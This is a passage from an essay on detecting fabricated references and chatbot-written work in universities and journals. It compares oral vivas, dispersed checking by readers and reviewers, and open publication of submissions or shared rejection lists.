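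Routine vivas let a university test students without accusing anyone, an advantage the comparison leaves out. A student who gives a poor answer can get a lower mark, and the university does not have to prove who wrote the essay. A student who has studied a chatbot's essay can still do well, but that matters less if the course is meant to test understanding. A ten-minute viva also leaves the examiner little time to put a nervous student at ease.

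### Relying on scattered checkers

The best argument for leaving the work to thousands of separate readers is that they know different things. The scholars who complained about being credited with works they had never written knew at once that the references were false. An ordinary reader can also catch errors that a journal missed. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that Erja Moore, an independent researcher in Finland, wanted to read some of the sources cited in a *Journal of Academic Ethics* article about whistleblowing and found that they did not exist.

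Senior reviewers and chairs at ICLR 2026 rejected hundreds of papers after GPTZero flagged them, and one editor found fabricated references in a quarter of the submissions from a single month. No central body could cover as wide a range of subjects as teachers, reviewers and editors do. An author also can't know in advance which editor or reader will look at the reference list, so even patchy checking may deter some carelessness.

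Moore's discovery also shows the weakness of this argument, since it came months after publication. If a paper has many curious readers, someone like Moore is likely to read it eventually. If each reader has a 1% chance of noticing a fabrication, independently of the others, 100 readers have a 63% chance of catching it. Ten readers have only about a 10% chance, and many papers have few careful readers.

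Scattered checkers also learn little from each other. A reviewer who notices a false reference may not report it, and an editor who rejects a manuscript has no routine way to warn the next journal. Suppose a paper contains a fabrication but is otherwise good enough to publish, and each journal independently has an 80% chance of catching the fabrication. If the author submits the paper unchanged to up to four journals in turn, it has a 59% chance of being accepted by one.

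Teachers, reviewers and editors rarely find out which errors they missed, so institutions cannot tell which checks are worth paying for. Volunteer reviewers are also tired, and ICML's survey suggests that some respond to the workload by using a model for part of the review, just when the number of manuscripts makes independent human judgement most valuable.

Publishing submissions, as STOC and ICLR do, would address part of this. Outsiders can then screen the papers, and later editors can see what an earlier version contained. In a survey that Kim and colleagues cite, machine-learning researchers thought that publishing reviews could also deter careless AI submissions. A shared list of rejected manuscripts would go further, but reference checkers still flag many genuine works, and one editor's mistake could count against an author at other journals. The list would need evidence for each flag,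 a way for authors to correct errors, and someone to run it.
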